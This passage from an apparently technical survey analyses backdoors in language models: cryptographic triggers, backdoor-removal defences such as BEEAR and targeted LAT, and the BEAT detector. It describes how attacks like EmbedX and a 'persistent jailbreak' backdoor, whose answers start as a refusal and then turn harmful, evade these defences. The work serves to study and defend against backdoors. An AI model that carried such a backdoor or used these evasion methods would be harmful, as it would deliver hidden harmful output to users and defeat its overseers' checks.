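Goldwasser and colleagues prove their theorem for any method of training the output layer, including methods designed to make it robust, as long as the method leaves no input too close to the boundary between the labels. They don't mention LAT, but their theorem implies that the backdoor would survive a miniature form of it, in which a defender perturbs the only hidden layer and retrains only the layer above it.

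No usable perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ covers the trigger shift. The decision boundary passes through zero, so its distance from $\phi(x)$ is at most $\|\phi(x)\|$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than that, no output layer can classify $x$ correctly under every perturbation within the bound. The trigger shift has length $2\|\phi(x)\|$, so covering it would require such an $\varepsilon$.

Defenders have more opportunities to remove a backdoor from a language model. A 32-layer model has more than twenty nonlinear layers above layer 9, and these can respond to a state and its reverse in unrelated ways. LAT can also change the layers below the perturbation, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their random-feature backdoors can persist when gradient descent changes the network.

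### Cryptographic checks in transformers

In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) build backdoors with cryptographic checks into transformers. According to Kaneko, they compile cryptographic functions directly into the weights and claim that the backdoors are unelicitable, meaning that a defender who can see the weights still can't find an input that sets them off. Kaneko notes that recovering the check from the weights may be infeasible.

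Unelicitability is a stronger claim than undetectability from queries because the defender has the weights, but it is weaker in that the defender may know something is wrong with the model. It also concerns only inputs. A model could be unelicitable in this sense and still show the target behaviour when someone perturbs a layer above the check, so unelicitability alone doesn't imply that a backdoor would survive BEEAR or LAT.

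An attacker has to write such a check into the weights because, as Kaneko proves, poisoned labels can't install it. Suppose an attacker can only supply training examples, which show the target behaviour exactly when the check passes. If the trained model can distinguish new triggers from other inputs, the training procedure has learned the check from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure. If the model fails to respond to a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the triggers and shows the target behaviour on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the defender's reconstruction is wrong on at most $\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$ of inputs. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a check from examples, poisoned labels can't teach it to a model.

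Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the secret involved all 16 positions, both scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. A rule on 16 numbers is too small to be cryptographically secure, but it is hard to learn by gradient-based training, which attackers use.

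Three published types of backdoor showed the same pattern. The attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% for triggers based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for those based on writing style, and 90% and 88% for those based on word statistics.

The defender in these experiments has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which BEEAR and LAT don't need. Kaneko also tried a more realistic source of labels for backdoors that required several strings to appear together. A trigger search proposed inputs, and the backdoored model's responses were used as the labels. This reconstructed the rule with 95% accuracy for up to eight strings. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten. The search would have no valid triggers to propose if the backdoor used a signature check.

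Kaneko's theorem narrows down who could use a cryptographic backdoor. Someone who publishes a finished model can edit its weights, but someone who plants text on the web for others to train on controls only data, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness. The theorem doesn't cover training inputs optimised against the secret key, so attacks through data may still be possible.

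### Removal without detection

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender might try to neutralise them without looking for them. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed doing this by averaging the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This protects against triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the size of the noise can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change, so this defence has the same weakness as the bound $\varepsilon$ in LAT.

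*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by querying the model on other inputs. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. Suppose we want 17 + 25 modulo 100. We pick a random number, say 60, and ask the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60, which gives 77 and 65. We then ask for 77 + 65, which gives 42. If each answer has an independent 85% chance of being right, all three are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted only the answer to 17 + 25 gains almost nothing, because the procedure almost never asks that question.

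The same approach works for a model $f$ whose correct outputs are close to a linear function. To get an answer for an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points $x$ and $x'$ on a line through $x^*$, at distances $r$ and $r'$ from it, and extrapolates:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{r' f(x) - r f(x')}{r' - r}.$$

The defender repeats this and takes the median. The sampling method ensures that each point, taken by itself, is a typical input, so the model's output on it is probably correct. If $x^*$ contains a valid signature, the signature never reaches the model, so even a perfect cryptographic check is useless to the attacker.

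This guarantee requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can test with a few labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, which the defender usually has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three such structures: linear functions, polynomials, and functions of yes-or-no inputs that a few strong patterns dominate, such as shallow decision trees. In the last case, the defender queries the model to find the patterns, measures their strength on fresh data, and builds an entirely new model from them. The defender doesn't need to assume anything about the attacker's design.

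The linear method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries it makes doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions $n$. But it magnifies errors, because random points in many dimensions tend to be far from $x^*$ and at nearly equal distances from it. With $r = 0.98$ and $r' = 0.99$, errors of 0.001 in opposite directions become an error of about 0.2. For a final error of at most $\delta$, the basic theorem requires the original model to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. For polynomials of degree $d$, errors can grow by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$.

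Nothing comparable exists for language models. A good answer to one prompt isn't a simple function of the answers to a few random prompts, and there may be many good answers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

Some defences may be unable to offer a guarantee for arbitrary networks. According to Kaneko's summary, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) show that a defender can feasibly recognise a triggered input when it arrives if the class of possible functions is efficiently learnable. Assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, this is not feasible for the class of all reasonably sized circuits. This limit applies to recognising triggers, which a defender who removes the behaviour doesn't have to do.

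No published theorem appears to settle whether latent removal works on a trained language model with a cryptographic check. A proof would need to show either that the search finds the check's output signal, in which case removal works, or that no feasible perturbation produces the hidden behaviour, in which case it fails. Researchers who hold the private key could at least measure the outcome by running the defence on either side of the check, as with a split trigger.

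## Backdoors designed with the removal method in mind

The 2024 tests of BEEAR and targeted LAT used only backdoor designs that predate the defences. An attacker today can read both papers and run BEEAR's public code before preparing a model. Under Zeng and colleagues' threat model, an attacker can poison training data, corrupt human feedback or train the whole model to misbehave when a trigger appears. The eight models they tested are a small sample of what such an attacker could supply.

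### Why the order of play matters

Write $D(b)$ for the model that results when defence $D$ treats a backdoored model $b$, and $A(D(b))$ for the attack success rate that remains. A test on a fixed list $L$ of backdoored models measures the left side of

$$\max_{b \in L} A(D(b)) \;\le\; \max_{b \in \mathcal{B}} A(D(b)),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ contains every backdoored model that an attacker could supply. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the right side. A longer list can reveal a failure, but a good result on it gives no such limit, because the attacker chooses $b$ after reading about $D$ and has no reason to choose something on the list.

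A small game with invented numbers shows how much the order can matter. Suppose there are two defences and two backdoors, with these attack success rates after treatment:

| | Backdoor A | Backdoor B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 5% | 90% |
| Defence 2 | 80% | 10% |

If the attacker commits first and the defender can see which backdoor they face, the attacker gets at most 10%. If the defender commits first and does so publicly, their best choice is defence 2, and the attacker then picks backdoor A and gets 80%. Each defence looks excellent against the backdoor it suits, so a paper that tested only that pairing would report a success.

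In practice, attackers and defenders adapt to each other in turn. An attacker can't redesign a model that someone has already downloaded, so the defender may be able to use a newer removal method that the backdoor wasn't designed to survive. But the defender doesn't know which design they face, or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

### Two ways to prepare for a defence

An attacker can find an assumption the defence relies on and build a backdoor that violates it. BEEAR works best if the trigger shifts all prompts in much the same way and if the behaviour the defender describes resembles the one the trigger causes. Targeted LAT needs the trigger shift to lie within its length bound. An attacker can learn all this from the papers without running the defence.

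Optimising the backdoor against a simulation of the defence takes more work. The attacker would run a copy of the defence on a candidate model, see how much of the backdoor survives, and adjust the model to make more of it survive. This would add a third optimisation around BEEAR's two, which is why Zeng and colleagues expected it to be difficult. To use gradients, the attacker would have to work out how a small change in the original weights affects the first perturbation, the weight update that follows, the next perturbation, and so on through every round.

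This is a good reason to expect gradient-based optimisation to take a lot of compute, but a weaker reason to expect every attacker to fail. An attacker could use trial and error, which needs no gradient through the defence. At under ten minutes a run, testing a hundred finished models would take less than 17 hours on one processor. Both published designs that researchers have tested against BEEAR took the easier route of targeting an assumption the defence makes.

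### EmbedX

*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) challenges the idea of a uniform shift with a backdoor that keeps the hidden states of triggered prompts statistically similar to those of ordinary prompts. The backdoor makes the model produce a fixed sentence inviting the user to click a malicious link. This sentence appeared on every triggered test prompt before BEEAR and on 82.0% of them afterward. Without the similarity constraints, BEEAR reduced the rate to 44.5%. The model scored about 44% on MMLU in both cases, so neither result comes from a broken model.

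The constraints therefore account for a difference of 37.5 percentage points. But BEEAR also did poorly without them, since 44.5% is far above anything left in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. The target behaviour may explain this, because nothing in a search that makes a model say "Sure" to harmful requests would direct it towards a sentence about a link. Yan and colleagues don't report which good and bad answers they gave BEEAR, and the experiment covers only one dataset.

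They credit the constraints with reducing the trigger shift, but a smaller shift shouldn't by itself defeat a search for bad behaviour. The triggered prompts produce a different answer, so their hidden states must differ from the clean ones in some way that affects later layers. BEEAR starts from a zero perturbation and searches for changes that alter the output, so a small but influential shift ought to be fairly easy to reach. Two groups of hidden states can also have similar statistics and still differ along one consistent direction. Measuring the shift for each prompt would show whether the constraints made the shifts less uniform or only smaller.

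If the shifts are shorter, targeted LAT might do better here than BEEAR did, because short shifts are more likely to lie within its bound. Nobody appears to have tried it. (The paper uses "latent adversarial training" to name part of its own attack, which is unrelated to the defence of that name.) The survey by Li and colleagues lists embedding-space attacks that fall outside a defence's behavioural assumptions as an open problem.

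### The persistent jailbreak backdoor

BEEAR did even worse against a backdoor from a later preprint, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). When triggered, the model gives answers that begin like ordinary refusals and turn harmful only later. The attacker controls the model's fine-tuning but needs no knowledge of the defender's data or settings, so the researchers did not optimise the backdoor against a simulation of any defence.

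They tested it on 208 harmful requests from AdvBench, and a language model judged whether each answer contained detailed harmful content. On Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR cut an ordinary backdoor's successes from 198 to 1, but the persistent backdoor's only from 205 to 203. The table gives their results for BEEAR and for further safety training (fine-tuning on 300 clean examples). The false-trigger rates are for harmful requests, before treatment.

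| Model | Backdoor | Attack success before | False-trigger rate | After further safety training | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long trigger | 97.1% | 1.4% | 14.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakLoRA-loss | 97.6% | 98.1% | 0.5% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Persistent | 98.6% | 1.4% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ordinary | 99.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 58.7% |
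| Qwen3.5-9B | Long trigger | 98.6% | 1.9% | 97.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Persistent | 95.2% | 0.5% | 85.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Human feedback | 26.9% | not given | 28.8% | 38.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Persistent | 98.6% | not given | 91.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Sleeper Agents | 93.2% | not given | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Persistent | 91.4% | not given | 92.8% | 88.9% |

One of the two measures in the original BEEAR tests counted any answer with a refusal phrase as safe, so it would have scored most of the persistent backdoor's harmful answers as safe even before treatment.

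BEEAR probably failed because it worked on the wrong part of the answer. Its search usually tries to make the model open with "Sure", and its training then restores the refusal. With the persistent backdoor, the model already opens with a refusal when the trigger is present, so neither step deals with what comes afterwards. The defence misses this backdoor because of how the defender described the unwanted behaviour, and would miss it even if every trigger shifted the hidden states in the same direction.

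A late turn to harm can't fully explain why the backdoor persists. Zhang and colleagues also trained a simpler version whose harmful content comes equally late. It succeeded 96.2% of the time, and further safety training alone reduced that to zero. They did not report running BEEAR on it, so it is unclear how much of BEEAR's failure comes from the delay.

### How far to trust the comparison

The same team built the attack and ran the defences, and had no incentive to get the best out of BEEAR. But on Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR nearly eliminated two of the ordinary backdoors, so the team had evidently set it up properly, and a poor configuration is unlikely to explain the 97.6% for the persistent backdoor.

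The check is less reassuring on Qwen3.5-9B, where BEEAR left even the ordinary backdoor at 58.7%. To keep this model useful, the researchers set BEEAR's learning rate to less than a hundredth of the value for Llama-3.1, following the Mistral setting in the original study. The training may have been too weak, but it still cut the long-trigger backdoor to 7.7%, so the learning rate can't explain everything. When a defence fails on an ordinary backdoor, its failure on a special one is little evidence that the special design made the difference.

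On Llama-2-7B, the comparison backdoor was planted through human feedback and starts at only 26.9%, whereas two backdoors of that kind started above 90% in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. Either the judge was much stricter here or the backdoor was not working properly, so its rise to 38.9% after BEEAR is not evidence about removal. The persistent backdoor's drop from 98.6% to 76.4% is BEEAR's largest effect on it in the table, but there is no working ordinary backdoor on that model to compare it with. In both Llama-2 experiments, the reported result for pruning (deleting the less important weights) equals the average of the other three defences, which looks like a copying error but doesn't affect the BEEAR figures.

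JailbreakLoRA-loss, a variant of a published attack, produces a model that complies with 98.1% of harmful requests that have no trigger, so it is better described as removing safety training than as planting a backdoor. The 89.9% it keeps after BEEAR is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor can resist the method. BEEAR was also poorly suited to repairing this model, because Zhang and colleagues took its examples of good answers from the model's own responses to harmful requests, and most of those would have been harmful. This supports the view of Li and colleagues that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably.

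The retests also help to show where BEEAR improves on ordinary safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary backdoor, further safety training worked just as well. The long trigger on Qwen and the Sleeper Agents backdoor on Mistral are better evidence for BEEAR, because safety training left them at 97.1% and 92.0%, while BEEAR left them at 7.7% and zero. The Mistral model came from Zeng and colleagues, who had tested it for insecure code, but the retest measured compliance with 88 harmful requests about code and cybersecurity. There is no false-trigger rate for this test, so some of the initial 93.2% may have been compliance that didn't depend on the trigger.

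On Gemma4-12B, the ordinary backdoors hardly worked even before treatment, with success rates of 1.4% and 22.0%. The persistent backdoor started at 95.7% and stayed at 95.2% or above after every treatment. The researchers also planted it in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, but treated those only with further safety training. Its success rate rose from 93.3% to 95.7% in the largest model and changed by one percentage point or less in the other two. No one has reported results for BEEAR on models of that size.

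### What removal costs

A defender can still remove the persistent backdoor with more safety training. Zhang and colleagues extended the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B and measured its general ability on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test.

| Treatment | Attack success | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| Safety training, 3 epochs | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| Safety training, 5 epochs | 85.6% | 41.8% |
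| Safety training, 7 epochs | 4.3% | 38.1% |
| Pruning 40% of weights | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| Pruning 50% of weights | 0.9% | 21.8% |

After seven epochs, or passes through the training data, the backdoor was nearly gone, but the model had lost 9.1 points on MMLU-Pro, about a fifth of its score. The test used 1,209 questions, so a loss that large is well beyond what chance would explain. Pruning half the weights also removed the backdoor, but the model lost more than half its score.

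Much of the capability loss from safety training came before any benefit. The first three epochs lowered the capability score by 4.9 points and barely weakened the backdoor. Epochs six and seven lowered the score by another 3.7 points and removed most of the backdoor. A defender who stopped when the score began to fall would have stopped too early, and without the trigger they would have had no sign that training through epoch seven would remove most of the backdoor.

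The trade-off may be less harsh than in these results, because seven passes through 300 examples is a crude treatment and a larger, more varied dataset might do less damage. BEEAR and targeted LAT both train on ordinary conversations alongside the safety data to limit such damage. But the researchers strengthened only the safety training, the pruning and a detection method. They ran BEEAR at a single strength on each model and gave no capability scores for it, so its trade-off against this backdoor is unknown.

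### Would secret settings help?

Defenders could make preparation harder by keeping some choices secret or changing them between runs. In the invented game above, a defender can secretly pick defence 1 with 45% probability and defence 2 with 55%. This holds the attacker to about 46% whichever backdoor the attacker chooses, which is much better than 80% but still far from safe.

The closest experiment comes from *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a detection method called BEAT. It looks for triggered prompts while a model is in use and leaves the backdoor in the weights. The defender keeps a probe, which is a harmful request that the model normally refuses. BEAT joins each incoming prompt to the probe and samples the first ten tokens of several answers. If the prompt contains a trigger, the model tends to stop refusing the probe, and BEAT flags the change.

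Yi and colleagues tested several attacks on their own method, BEAT. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt looks more suspicious than a random untriggered one, where 50% is chance. BEAT normally scored 99.84%, but its score fell to 42.58% when the attacker knew the probe and built a backdoor that made an exception for it. The researchers reply that a defender can keep the probe secret and keep changing it. This is reasonable, since many harmful requests could serve as the probe, but they did not test it.

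They also tried a backdoor that delays its harmful content, and the score fell to 47.41%. Sampling 50 tokens instead of 10 brought it back up to 96.08%. Against the persistent backdoor, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, BEAT caught none of the triggered prompts at 10 to 20 tokens, 98% at 30 and all of them at 50. But the probes in this test came from the same collection of harmful requests as the attack's training data. With probes from another collection, BEAT never caught more than 23%, and at the length where it caught the most, it flagged a clean model just as often. Zhang and colleagues then modified the backdoor, which took about as much training as the original, and BEAT caught nothing at any length up to 50 tokens.

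Keeping a defence's settings secret helps only if the attacker needs to know them. The attacker who made an exception for one probe needed to know that probe, but the designers of the persistent backdoor didn't, because BEAT by default samples only the first ten tokens of an answer, whatever the probe, and their backdoor's harmful content comes later. Similarly, a BEEAR user could hide the layer, the number of perturbed tokens and the choice of harmful requests, and a LAT user could hide the layers and the bound. This should hinder an attacker who has optimised a model against one particular simulation of removal. It would probably have done little against EmbedX or the persistent backdoor, whose designers didn't use such information. No one seems to have tested either design against secret or varied removal settings.

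A defender who keeps the removal settings secret also has few good ones to choose from. BEEAR generally works best at layers 9 to 12 in the models it was tested on, so an attacker could prepare for all of those layers. A defender who chose from a wider range would sometimes use settings that work badly.

Hiding a backdoor from a defence can also weaken it. In another of BEAT's self-tests, the attacker pushed the model's answers to triggered prompts closer to those of a clean model. When the attacker pushed hardest, BEAT's score fell from 99.7% to 80.0%, but the attack success rate also fell, from 60% to 15%. The persistent backdoor avoided this trade-off, with a success rate of 98.6% and a false-trigger rate of 1.4%, so defenders can't assume that a stealthy backdoor will be weak.

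### A broader definition of unwanted behaviour

If BEEAR failed because it examined only the start of the answer, the natural fix is for the defender to describe bad behaviour that starts later. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this fix using ordinary training instead of a perturbation search. Their defender knew exactly how the triggered answers began and trained the model to keep refusing after that opening. Attack success fell from 98.6% to 4.3%, but the MMLU-Pro score also fell, from 47.5% to 42.9%, and the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed completely fell from 74.9% to 60.6%. When the defender also knew the trigger, the attack never succeeded, but the share of prompts followed completely fell further, to 53.2%.

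On MMLU-Pro, the model lost 4.6 points after training by the defender who knew the opening. It lost 4.9 points after ordinary safety training with the same settings, which left the backdoor at 98.1%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the training procedure, and a gentler procedure with the same information might keep more of the model's ability.

A real defender wouldn't know the exact opening, but they could write many refusals that turn into compliance and use them as bad answers in BEEAR's search. The objective suits this well. Let $u$ be a refusal, $v$ a harmful continuation and $e$ the end of the answer. The good answer is $u$ followed by $e$, and the bad answer is $u$ followed by $v$. If the loss adds up over tokens, the quantity that the search minimises for prompt $x$ is

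$$\mathcal{L}(uv) - \mathcal{L}(ue) = \log P(e \mid x, u, \delta) - \log P(v \mid x, u, \delta).$$

The refusal shared by the good and bad answers cancels out, so the search targets only perturbations $\delta$ that make the model continue harmfully where it should have stopped. The training step then trains the model to stop there. The preference objective in targeted LAT has the same property, because it also compares a good answer with a bad one under the same perturbation. Neither method has a published test with bad answers that contain a refusal followed by harmful text.

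Such a test could well succeed against the persistent backdoor. It wouldn't restore a general guarantee, because the next attacker could read about the new definition and choose a behaviour outside it. This may be easy, since the target behaviour in EmbedX was just a link. A wider definition would require the defender to write more examples and would make the training affect more behaviour, which may bring back the loss of capability.

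### No known backdoor trained against LAT

Neither attack paper tested targeted LAT. Against these designs, targeted LAT has some advantages over BEEAR. It perturbs the whole prompt at four depths, and it uses complete harmful responses as its bad answers, so its training covers much more than the first word. But those answers comply from the start, so the model is never trained to stop after a refusal while under attack. How LAT would fare against the persistent backdoor is an open question.

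A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no backdoor optimised against a simulation of LAT, but the search was narrow, so one may well exist. Developing such an attack would take a lot of compute, because every training step of LAT includes a fresh search for each prompt, and the attacker would have to repeat much of that work for each candidate. This may explain why the search found none, but it doesn't show that the defence would hold. A first test could run targeted LAT on the existing persistent backdoor, which would take less compute and require no new attack.
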